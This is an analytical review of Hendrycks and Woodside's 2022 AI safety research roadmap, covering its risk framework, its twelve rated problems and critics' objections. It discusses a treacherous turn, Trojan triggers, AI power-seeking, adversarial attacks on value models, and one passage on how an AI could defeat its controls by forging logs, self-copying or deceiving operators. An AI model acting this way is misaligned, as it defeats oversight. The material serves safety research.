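# "Open Problems in AI X-Risk": Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 research roadmap

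## The 2021 paper, the 2022 sequence and their account of how catastrophes arise

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, lists twelve research problems in AI safety, the field that tries to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or anything else that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote the list for people who work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and who want to reduce this risk. For each problem, they explain how it bears on existential risk, describe what researchers were doing about it at the time, and rate its importance, neglectedness and tractability (roughly, how easily research can make progress on it).

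The roadmap was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 June 2022 and also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two other sites where people who worry about AI catastrophe post and criticise each other's work. It is the fifth post in the sequence Pragmatic AI Safety. A sixth and final post, with tips on doing good research, was promised in the introduction but seems never to have appeared. In a companion paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set out the account of risk behind the posts more carefully.

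When they wrote the roadmap, Hendrycks was in the last year of a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and Woodside was a third-year undergraduate at Yale, on leave to work with him.

### From the academic paper to the roadmap

Most of the material was about a year old. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had already laid out many of the same problems for an academic readership. Hendrycks's co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They sorted the problems into four areas:

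- Robustness: building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events.
- Monitoring: detecting malicious use, checking predictions and finding functions in a model that nobody expected.
- Alignment: building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning against wider dangers in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks.

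They argue for starting early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The designers of the early Internet did not consider security, and decades of patches have not fully fixed the resulting problems. People also need time to find flaws in proposed solutions. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone spotted the error. Engineers also cannot simply rely on what they know about ordinary software, because programmers do not write the rules that a trained model follows. Training produces those rules as numerical weights, which do not separate into modules and which no short patch can make free of errors.

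All of this is deliberately written in conventional engineering terms, with little mention of extinction. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and had kept existential risk implicit, or written "permanent catastrophe", so as not to alienate readers. He wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety, and he thought the problems needed thousands of people. He thought arguments from alignment philosophy would not attract that many, but interesting problems might if solving them earned prestige.

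The roadmap includes the full discussion of existential risk that the paper left out. Hendrycks and Woodside say that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to it. The roadmap covers many of the same areas as the paper, with a few additions, and often gives a different reason for the same research. In the paper, for instance, a robust model is one that an attacker cannot fool with disguised malware. In the roadmap, the concern is that one AI system might learn a stand-in for human values and another might optimise against it, finding inputs that score well but are terrible. Hendrycks and Woodside do not claim to cover everything. They kept to problems that suit experimental machine learning and that researchers can work on without making AI more capable in general.

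The paper and the sequence justify the same work differently, so someone who studies malware detectors because of the paper's argument has no particular reason to focus on the cases that matter for extinction. Hendrycks and Woodside warn in the sequence that research only loosely tied to existential risk can drift away from it, and they want researchers and grantmakers who care about reducing that risk to keep steering the research back.

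The sequence has three pillars:

- Machine-learning precedents: safety researchers should copy what works in machine learning, breaking large goals into small problems with objective measures that many people can work on at once.
- Minimal capabilities externalities: they should show by measurement that their methods do not also make AI systems more capable in general.
- The sociotechnical view: preventing catastrophe takes work on incentives, protocols and the culture of organisations as well as on the technology.

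The third pillar carries the theory of how catastrophes happen.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika take their vocabulary from the people who run chemical plants and other dangerous facilities. A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. For any given hazard they write:

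Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how common the hazard is. The "×" means only that the three terms interact, not that they can be multiplied to calculate a risk.

The owners of a plant that might leak poisonous chemicals can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from where people live, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The four research areas can be described in the same terms. Alignment reduces the hazard by making the model itself less dangerous. Robustness reduces vulnerability, like the protective clothing, and monitoring reduces exposure. Systemic safety can reduce all three, since it concerns the organisations and society around the model.

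Monitoring fits awkwardly as a way to reduce exposure. Putting a chemical plant in the desert keeps people away from the chemicals whether or not anyone is watching, but a detector reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the alarm in time. Hendrycks and Woodside include a similar objection among the criticisms of anomaly detection, that spotting a rogue system does not help once it is virtually unstoppable.

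A longer form of the equation also divides by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. This is a useful correction for most accidents. For an existential catastrophe, the ability to cope is zero by definition, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is limitlessly great. That is a fair way of saying that such events are in a class of their own, but it doesn't help to set priorities among existential risks, because they all come out infinite. Ranking them requires knowing how probable each one is.

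### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe a dependable system by counting the nines in its success rate. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% gives k = 1, and 99.99% gives k = 4. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

In most industries, systems eventually become reliable enough that further improvement is not worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such point, because one failure is final. To illustrate the value of further reliability, they assume that catastrophe strikes at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), an assumption they call simplistic. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 (three nines of reliability), civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average and has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. At 1 in 10,000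 (four nines), the average rises to 10,000 years and the chance of surviving the century to about 99%. A fifth nine would multiply the average by ten again, so the benefit of each further nine does not diminish.

The formula leaves out how hard each nine is to achieve, and the later ones are usually much harder. The constant rate is also doubtful for AI. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the danger to be concentrated around the years when systems first outstrip human control, and an average lifetime of 10,000 years means little if most of the risk falls within one decade. The argument does support the more modest claim that a safety method already working 99% of the time may still be well worth improving.

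### Against the root cause

After an accident, investigators used to work backwards along a chain of events to find the one that set it off. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this is a poor way to understand failures in complex systems. They follow safety researchers including Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, and the sociologist Charles Perrow. A chain includes only linear causes, each producing the next, but real systems also have feedback loops, several causes acting at once, and small disturbances that grow. On this view, safety is an emergent property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, rather than a property of any one part.

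The 2021 paper's example of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what a chain of events can leave out. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An investigator who stopped at the unsafe design would miss that Boeing had made those design choices to keep up with its competitors and had pressured the inspectors who might have objected. Fixing only the design would leave the same pressures in place, and they could make the next design unsafe too.

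This account of catastrophes affects which AI research projects deserve support. Safety researchers often ask how a proposal would directly reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside call the question well-intentioned but think it excludes too much. They point out that rising national wealth reduces child mortality, though one can rarely credit it with saving a particular child. Smoking causes cancer, although many smokers never get it. Similarly, work that makes safety features cheaper or operators more alert could matter a great deal even if nobody can name the disaster it prevented.

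The factors Hendrycks and Mazeika list include resources, such as whether a safety team exists, how many people it has and how much computing power it has. They also include pressure from competitors, deadlines, the public and regulators, and incentives, such as whether anyone is rewarded for safety work that does not advance capabilities. Other factors are the prudence of leaders, cuts to inspection and maintenance, and alarm fatigue, where operators who have heard too many false alarms start ignoring them. The list also covers the design habits of safety-critical industries. Engineers layer several defences so that one can catch what another misses, give each component no more power than its task needs, and make sure that no agent can misuse the system alone.

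One reader on the EA Forum objected that the attack on reductionism goes too far. The reader argued that breaking a system into parts fails only if one then adds the parts up linearly. Epidemiologists, for example, successfully model a nonlinear process from simple components, using statistics and repeated calculation. The same reader noted that the sequence itself splits the problem into lists of separate items. This second objection is more damaging, because a list of contributing factors does not show how they interact, and Hendrycks and Woodside give little guidance on which interactions matter most or how strong they are. It also becomes hard to say which projects do not belong once a project no longer has to show a direct link to the danger.

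### Why safety culture comes first

Hendrycks and Mazeika single out one factor on the list, safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build a system. They repeat Leveson's judgement that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". In the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside apply this to their own field, reporting that many machine-learning researchers in 2022 rolled their eyes at talk of alignment or safety. They think it would help to offer these researchers interesting, well-defined problems, with money and prizes attached, rather than scold them, so that safety becomes an ordinary thing for a good researcher to work on. In this sense the roadmap is itself an attempt to change the culture, and it includes adversarial robustness partly because that topic helps to do so.

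The ranking has thin support. In *SERI MATS*, a set of exercises for a training programme in which Hendrycks led a stream, Kay complained that the argument amounts to "Leveson said so" and asked for at least a poll of experts. Kay also doubted that safety culture is a separate factor, since the safety team's budget and size both shape it and result from it. Both points hold up. If culture includes most of the other factors, calling it the most important one is not very informative. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that nobody can run a controlled trial here, because nobody could observe anything after an existential catastrophe. They rely instead on what has helped in other dangerous industries. That seems sensible, but although it shows that culture matters, it doesn't show that culture matters more than the other factors.

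The idea reappears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorts the sources of AI catastrophe into four groups, including failures inside organisations. By then all three worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. In its own summary of the organisational risks, CAIS recommends a safety-oriented culture, rigorous audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.

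### Spreading the bets

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that if many factors contribute to a catastrophe, people should work on many of them. Individual researchers should specialise, but the field as a whole should hold a portfolio of approaches, because a field that puts everything into the most promising one has nothing left if it fails. Their cautionary example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The safety community had put a very large share of its effort there while the wider field was making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning. With a portfolio, researchers also don't have to settle every big question first, such as whether AI will improve gradually or all at once.

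A commenter on the Alignment Forum who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) thought the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, accepting a slightly lower expected return, whereas the aim in AI safety is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The commenter argued that the allocation of researchers should depend on where each person is most productive and how much one more person adds to each line of work. The first few people in a new line may each add more than the one before, since research is hard to do alone, but after that each extra person adds less. If an approach only works once it is fully mature, concentrating everyone on the one most likely to succeed could even be right. On balance, the commenter still favoured a varied portfolio, because trying several approaches teaches the field which of them work.

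The objection refutes the portfolio analogy, but most of the recommendation still holds. When a line of work gets crowded, the next researcher does more good elsewhere. That reason to spread out has nothing to do with variance, but it makes the conclusion depend on how crowded each line is, which the portfolio analogy obscures.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that the factors in safety multiply. This argument works much better for success than for risk. If risk were literally the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, halving any one term would halve the risk whatever the other two were, so a field could send everyone to work on the term that is easiest to halve. But suppose a good outcome needs three things: a safety method that works, a developer willing to pay for it, and rivals who do not race ahead with something worse. If these have independent chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1,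 the chance of getting all three is about 8%. Perfecting the method raises that only to 9%, while raising the last figure from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it to 16%. Hendrycks and Woodside must mean something like this when they warn against working on the most important factor and leaving the others at zero. This supports working on the weakest factor, which may or may not require a broad portfolio.

### Systems smarter than their overseers

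Leveson and Perrow studied aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, none of which can outwit their operators. Another reader on the EA Forum raised related objections. The reader asked who would enforce a safety culture while companies and countries race each other, and how a discipline that learns from accidents would help if the first one might leave no chance to learn. The reader also asked why methods humans developed for human systems should apply to something more intelligent than any human, and whether systems theory implies that the AI should be in charge, if control normally runs from the more capable party to the less capable one.

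The 2021 paper partly answers the first question. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a large research community will make safety cheaper and give regulators ready-made standards, which would weaken the temptation to cut corners but not end the race. The second question is harder for them, as they concede by setting the ability to cope at zero in their own equation. Researchers can practise only on the failures of present, weaker systems. The sequence does not really answer the last two questions.

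Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks's doctoral research, took up the theme in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023), arguing that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, made of many parts that adapt to their surroundings and to each other, like cities or financial markets. Attempts to control such systems tend to go wrong. For example, a city may build a highway to relieve congestion, but the new road attracts more drivers and makes traffic worse. Steinhardt concluded that the standard engineering virtues of reliability, modularity and redundancy would not be enough for AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend redundancy, but the two positions can be reconciled by distinguishing redundant safeguards around a model, which help, from redundant copies of a function inside a network, which make it harder to analyse.

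The sharpest reply in the comments accused Steinhardt of circular reasoning, because "complex" partly means "hard to understand" and therefore hard to control. That objection is not quite right, since he defines complexity by parts that adapt, not by difficulty. The commenter's better point was that most of Steinhardt's examples involve a single attempt at control, whereas governments and engineers usually get to try again and learn from what went wrong. The commenter therefore found the theory too gloomy, while the EA Forum reader found it useless because people may get only one attempt with AI. The commenter also argued that modularity deserved more credit, as the separation of powers may have prevented abuses that nobody counts, and that people have killed far more of each other on purpose than accidents have. The claim about killing may well be right, but it does little to weaken Hendrycks's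 framework, which treats malicious use as a hazard alongside accidents.

Another commenter on the same post was more constructive, suggesting that researchers might apply Leveson's own method, which treats safety as a problem of control, if they could learn to identify and edit separate modules inside a neural network. In Leveson's scheme, each level of an organisation constrains the level below and receives reports back, from the government at the top down to the machine.

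Something close to this has since been done, though for institutions and not inside the network. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, applies the scheme to loss of control over AI. Its author had used one of Leveson's generic diagrams as a starting point for modelling that risk at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. On this account, anyone in charge of keeping a system safe needs four things: a way to sense what is going on, an understanding of it, a way of deciding, and the power to act. An analyst asks how each of the four could fail at each level. A company that deploys an AI agent senses what it does mainly through logs, so the company loses that information if the agent forges its logs or copies itself on to computers the company does not monitor. A regulator may receive good information but lack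 the staff to make sense of it, or lobbyists may have distorted its judgement.

The essay also addresses the question that the sequence left open. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system with general abilities could, in principle, act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it, by persuading voters, influencing lawmakers, sabotaging research or deceiving its operators. Each success would weaken the remaining controls, so loss of control looks more like a self-reinforcing process than a single event. Automating AI research, even without ill intent, also removes people from the process, including potential whistleblowers. Because the system itself may work against its controls, preventing accidents becomes more like computer security, where designers have to assume an intelligent opponent.

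That is a real advance on the 2022 account, in which contributing factors mostly do their damage passively. So far, though, it is a way of asking questions. The essay gives no probabilities and no example of the method exposing a weakness that a simpler analysis had missed. A commenter on *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, a LessWrong dialogue, had made a similar complaint about the whole approach, saying that the classical arguments about AI risk had become clearer over the previous couple of years and that the complex-systems arguments had some catching up to do.

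## The twelve research problems and their ratings

Hendrycks and Woodside left purely theoretical work off the list because they wanted problems that suit experiments. They also left out some popular research to avoid capabilities externalities. For example, they excluded training models on people's preferences between two summaries, because people tend to prefer the output of smarter models.

For each problem, Hendrycks and Woodside also sketch what advanced work could look like and list criticisms. They do not agree with every criticism, and include them mainly out of humility and so that readers know the arguments. Under two further headings, they consider how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much solving the problem would speed up general progress.

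The ratings run from one to three. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the same ratings, define importance as how much risk substantial progress would remove, neglectedness as how underexplored a problem is, and tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring. They call the numbers rough estimates and expect them to change.

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
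|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Trojan models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
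| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The twelve problems differ mostly in neglectedness. Nine of them get the top mark for importance. Hendrycks and Woodside do not combine the three scores, but multiplying them puts power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making and cyberdefence in a tie for first with 18, and transparency last with 3.

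### Alignment

A power-averse model would avoid gaining more power than it needs. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to acquire power and keep it. People also have a reason to build such systems because they are more useful. If such a system's goals are wrong, it could permanently disempower humanity. Hendrycks and Woodside add that a single failure is less likely to be fatal if several agents share power, and that power is more likely to stay spread out if the agents are not constantly trying to overpower each other.

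Hendrycks and Woodside suggest several ways to keep agents from gaining more power than they need. Before an agent starts a task, another model could predict what kinds of power the task requires, and how much. Models could also detect agents that are gaining too much, and developers could penalise agents for it. Some agents might have an intrinsic aversion to power. Almost none of this existed in 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside were working on penalties, limits and ways to estimate a model's power, and knew of no other attempts. They therefore expected easy gains, but rated tractability at two because research on agents that make long sequences of decisions was less developed than other machine learning research.

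Hendrycks and Woodside include the criticism that nobody will want power-averse models, since no army would ask for this feature unless its rivals had also agreed to it, and few organisations want to limit their own power. Another criticism is that the drive for power follows from having goals, so any effort to counteract it must fail. The lack of demand is the harder problem. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that power-averseness makes models less capable by default and will have to withstand competition. The claim that failure is inevitable goes too far, because an agent seeks power only as far as it benefits from doing so, and a penalty changes that benefit. But developers need a way to measure power before they can penalise it, and an agent that gains from power has a reason to find forms of it that the measure misses.

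Honest AI, the second alignment problem, concerns models that assert only what they believe. This is narrower than truthfulness, since a model that states a false belief is honest but wrong. Hendrycks and Woodside chose the narrower aim because truthfulness also requires accuracy, and making a model more accurate makes it more capable.

Hendrycks and Woodside are concerned about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and carries out its real plans once they no longer can. If the system could not lie, its operators could ask it about its plans. If it could lie but researchers could detect the lie, they would at least have a warning. Success would mean reliably detecting when a model's outputs conflict with its internal representations, and training models so that people can be justifiably confident of their honesty.

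At the time, researchers were showing that models can lie, and were finding clusters of true and false statements inside them. A LessWrong commenter was surprised that the entry did not mention "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem posed by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show. The model may have information that someone has tampered with the cameras, but its predictions will still show a scene where nothing looks wrong. The problem is how to get the model to report that information. Woodside, posting as ThomasW, replied that the sequence was about empirical work, but that a forthcoming paper by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt could count as an empirical attempt at something similar.

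In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues put honesty under monitoring, reasoning that people overseeing a model need outputs that faithfully represent what it understands. The roadmap lists it under alignment instead. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Woodside concede that lie detection fits monitoring better, but say they kept it with the other approach to honesty for simplicity.

Hendrycks and Woodside criticize honesty research for its contrived experiments, in which researchers goad models into lying, and for its fragile tools, which a future model aware of them might evade. They also mention that a completely honest model might be very unpleasant to live with. A more worrying criticism is that selecting for models that are both powerful and honest might produce models that seek power without knowing it. Such a model would pass an honesty test because, as far as it knew, it had nothing to hide, so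 developers would still need to check what it does.

Moral decision-making research aims to build models that understand ethics and act on it. Hendrycks and Woodside want models to represent things that are good in themselves, such as pleasure, autonomy, knowledge and friendship, along with moral considerations such as special obligations to one's children. They favor these over everyday preferences about films or summaries because AI might change the world so much that such preferences stop mattering, while wellbeing would still matter. An "artificial conscience" could also block a morally suspect action before an agent takes it. Ideally, a model would detect when a moral principle applies, choose an action accordingly, check the result and adjust.

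Since nobody knows which moral theory is right, Hendrycks and Woodside also propose an automated moral parliament. Agents would submit their decisions to this body, which would sit inside the AI system and represent the ethical beliefs of many stakeholders. Members who were unsure of a judgement could ask people for help. Hendrycks and Woodside think this would make the system less likely to overlook an important moral consideration than if it followed only one theory. The parliament would also be harder to game, because an action would have to satisfy several judges, and it might restrain rogue agents faster than humans could.

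Hendrycks and Woodside do not expect the parliament to solve every problem, and they do not specify a voting rule. The lack of a voting rule is a large gap, since people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about how much weight each view deserves. The protection against gaming depends on the members making different mistakes. If developers train them all on the same text, most of them may wrongly approve the same action.

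Another criticism is that few machine-learning researchers have studied normative ethics, so the field might produce poor work that becomes influential. Critics also worry that handing moral decisions to machines could reduce human autonomy. Some would rather models learn what people actually do than follow abstract theories.

Automated moral philosophy, also called value clarification, would use AI to improve the values themselves. Moral attitudes have changed on many questions within a few decades, and present values probably still contain mistakes. If powerful AI systems entrench the values people hold when building them, those mistakes could become permanent, which is known as value lock-in. A successful system would write original and important philosophy, or point out inconsistencies in existing views. For current research on this problem, Hendrycks and Woodside write only "Nothing".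 The 2021 paper includes some first steps, such as building a system that scores well in the philosophy olympiad or one that predicts how influential a philosophy paper will be.

Critics might say that moral philosophy never makes progress, that sufficiently intelligent systems will be good at it anyway, or that nobody will trust moral progress that comes from a machine. Trust is less of a problem for a system that only points out inconsistencies, because people can check those themselves.

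### Robustness

Many of the alignment proposals rely on one model to evaluate another, as a power estimator, a lie detector or a conscience. Researchers working on adversarial robustness study whether these models can withstand a system trying to get past them.

In a typical experiment, an attacker takes an image x that a classifier f labels correctly and looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong, subject to

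‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

This limit on the size of the change keeps the altered image close enough to the original that a person would still label it correctly. Hendrycks and Woodside think the dangerous attacks will not be limited in this way. Future attacks may be large, visible and of a kind nobody has seen before, and there may be no person checking the inputs.

Hendrycks and Woodside are particularly concerned about networks that learn to approximate human values. A network that scores outcomes by how good they are for people will overrate some of them, and a second network optimizing for a high score will tend to find those outcomes, because they are easier to reach than good ones. Making the scorer more robust makes its errors harder to exploit, and once they are hard enough, the easiest way to get a high score is to bring about something that really is good.

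Hendrycks and Woodside say that a fully robust value function should be safe to optimise. This is close to true by definition if "fully robust" means that an optimiser can find no serious errors to exploit. They do not say how much robustness short of that would be enough. In 2022, researchers were far from full robustness. No model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits, and training vision models to resist attacks sharply reduced their accuracy on ordinary images.

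That drawback is one of the listed criticisms. Others are that most researchers study small changes to images, and that little of what they learn carries over to text. Another is that any two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, in which case the scorer would help the optimiser cheat. Hendrycks and Woodside give no argument that collusion is inevitable, but if it is even fairly likely, robustness alone is not enough.

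The 2021 paper has a separate entry on rare and extreme events. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise when to disregard a stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They also cited the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The roadmap mentions unusual events in its introduction to robustness, but its only robustness entry is about adversaries. Dropping the separate entry is odd in a list about the rarest and worst outcomes, and Hendrycks and Woodside do not explain why they did it.

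### Monitoring

Anomaly detectors look for inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before, and can then alert a person or switch the system to a cautious fallback. They might reveal malicious use, deception or a new and unwanted goal, and they could find engineered pathogens in hospitals. Hendrycks and Mazeika match the twelve problems to eight hazards. Anomaly detection helps with four of those hazards, and only cooperative AI helps with the same number. A successful detector would spot rogue AI systems with plenty of time to respond. In 2021, though, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag random noise as unusual. One criticism is that a detector protects people from a hazard without removing it. Another is that better surveillance makes totalitarianism more feasible.

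Research on interpretable uncertainty would help operators know when to trust a model. When a well-calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Hendrycks and Woodside compare a model's uncertainty estimates to the dials in a chemical plant, which operators may start to ignore if the readings are unreliable. An advanced model would also express its uncertainty in a useful form, such as a 60% chance of an event if another event happens and 25% if it does not.

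They advise against relying on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. However, the score mixes calibration with accuracy. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which days will be wet. Learning to do so would improve the score, but that would be a gain in capability. The main criticism of the whole area is that it helps operators without making the model itself less dangerous.

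A Trojan model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. In an example from the 2021 paper, a face-recognition system lets an intruder into a building because they are wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such behaviour by tampering with the training data or the model's weights. Hendrycks and Woodside see Trojans as a small-scale version of the treacherous turn, one that researchers can already study. Success would mean reliably detecting Trojans and reconstructing their triggers. The methods may not transfer to a real treacherous turn, because most Trojans at the time only made a classifier give the wrong label, and a system may hide its plans very differently from the way a human attacker hides a Trojan.

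### The case against transparency

Transparency research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable. If it succeeded, people could predict how a model would behave in a new situation without testing it, and uncover deception or unexpected abilities. Hendrycks and Woodside give it the top rating for importance and the bottom rating for both neglectedness and tractability. They also give it a far longer list of criticisms than any other problem.

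Some of the criticisms concern the field's record. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without solid results. Researchers had tried and failed to find functions that someone else had planted in a model, and they lacked good ways to measure progress. On this view, people who want to detect deception or Trojans should work on those problems directly.

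Other criticisms suggest that the goal may be impossible. Models have become more opaque as they have improved. People cannot fully explain their own thinking either; if they could, committed students could always surpass their teachers. Even simple statistical methods give results that are hard to put into words, such as the main patterns of variation that principal component analysis finds in a set of faces. Labeling every neuron might not help much if a typical label were "responds to whiskers at certain angles and sometimes to the letter A on a keyboard."

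Hendrycks and Woodside also apply the arguments about complex systems from earlier in the sequence. Studying each part separately works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. A group of people who each understand one part of a model may not understand the whole. And if a less intelligent person could reliably predict what a more intelligent one would do, the two would be about equally intelligent.

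The criticisms of the track record are the most convincing. Hendrycks and Woodside clearly share them, since they give much the same reasons for the low tractability rating. The arguments that the goal is impossible are weaker. People can sometimes catch a cleverer person in a lie without being able to predict everything that person will do. Researchers can also inspect and alter every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

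These arguments are also hard to reconcile with the entry on honest AI, where Hendrycks and Woodside suggest analysing a model's internal representations to find out which statements it treats as true. That is a kind of transparency research, yet they rate honesty as more neglected and more tractable than transparency. The best explanation is that honesty researchers are looking for something specific and can test whether they have found it. This is a good reason to choose narrow targets, but it does not show that looking inside models is hopeless.

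### Systemic safety

Cyberdefence is the only problem with the top mark for tractability, because it mostly applies existing machine learning. Hendrycks and Woodside want better tools for detecting intruders and malicious software. These could prevent the theft of a powerful model, keep hackers from redirecting a safe one, and make a cyberattack less likely to start a war between great powers. They exclude tools that automatically probe systems for weaknesses, since attackers could use them too. They give cyberdefence only two for importance because reckless groups might build dangerous systems of their own anyway. The roadmap also includes a stronger criticism, that it makes little difference who controls a system if the system is unsafe.

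The work on epistemics, meaning how people form beliefs and judge evidence, is meant to help political leaders. AI systems could forecast world events, raise considerations a leader has missed and point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. Hendrycks and Woodside are thinking of crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders had to decide quickly and a mistake could have been catastrophic. They call the area tentative because it would be less useful for safety if capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid. They say that forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related, but they include the criticism that prediction is the essence of intelligence, which would make these externalities harder to avoid. They also include the objection that leaders who rely on forecasts may become more vulnerable to rare disasters, which forecasters are likely to miss.

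Cooperative AI concerns how AI systems deal with people and with each other. It aims to reduce failures of cooperation, including situations that are bad for everyone but that nobody can escape alone. Hendrycks and colleagues had mentioned it in 2021 only as an area that might emerge. Even well-aligned systems can fail to cooperate. If each superintelligence faithfully served one person, the systems and their owners could still end up in conflict. The research would succeed if it produced agents that help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals, perhaps supported by a system for tracking agents' reputations.

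Cooperative systems might also restrain one that seeks power, but only if together they are more powerful than it is. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the most intelligent system would not automatically win, just as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. They suggest tracking the chips used for AI so that no single system gains too much power. But they acknowledge that small advantages sometimes grow, and that a few actors at the top may come to dominate. The comparison with people is also weak, since human abilities vary within a fairly narrow range and people cannot copy themselves. This approach is in some tension with power-averseness, because the cooperating systems must be willing to hold enough power to restrain the power-seeking one.

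The criticism most specific to this area is that AI systems that cooperate well might collude against people. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that a disposition to help strangers does not make collusion easier, because collusion usually depends on a closed group and secrecy, while cooperation can be open to anyone and benefits from honesty. The distinction is reasonable, but an open group of AI systems could still have interests that conflict with those of humans. Another criticism is that closer connections let failures spread faster.

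A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside's post on the EA Forum questioned whether cooperative AI is neglected. Google Scholar listed nearly 10,000 papers from 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. The reader asked how much of this work helps reduce existential risk. Much of it may not, since Hendrycks and Woodside warn that some research strategies would simply make agents better at playing games. Cooperative AI's top mark for neglectedness is therefore defensible if it refers only to research on cooperative dispositions. But they give adversarial robustness the lowest mark because the field as a whole is crowded, even though they say the parts most relevant to future AI are neglected. If they had judged both fields by the same standard, the two ratings would be closer.

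### Possible additional areas

Hendrycks and Woodside left three topics off the main list. One is mesa-optimisation, in which training for one goal produces a system that pursues another. They group it with "intrasystem goals", which arise when a system divides a large goal among its parts and some parts start to put their own goals first. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to a company in which a department gains power and steers the company away from its original purpose. Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers could not make much progress until AI agents were better at delegating tasks to each other. Researchers could instead study which kinds of solution training tends to favour, but theorists had already worked on that heavily in the late 2010s. Hendrycks and Woodside thought proving guarantees about a model's behaviour from its weights was more promising.

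Another problem is proxy gaming, where a system scores well on a stand-in for a goal while missing the goal itself. In 2021, it was part of the alignment section, with the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way and crashing into other boats instead of finishing the race. By 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside no longer thought it was clearly a separate area. They thought it combined adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and detecting unexpected abilities, applied to agents that make a series of decisions. The drawback is that researchers in each field can improve results on their own benchmarks without anyone testing whether agents still game proxies.

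The last problem is irreversibility. The 2021 paper recommends agents that prefer actions people can easily undo. One way to build them is to reward agents for keeping many options open. But having many options is also a form of power, so this method might encourage the power-seeking that work on another problem in the list is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred moral parliaments, value clarification and cooperative AI as ways to avoid permanent mistakes about values.

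## How the Center for AI Safety used the roadmap

CAIS first used the roadmap as reading for newcomers. In the summer of 2022, it announced a public online course, Introduction to ML Safety, and told prospective students that the roadmap covers most of the same areas. The course is for people who already know machine learning. CAIS thought most existing material suited them poorly because it was written for readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI.

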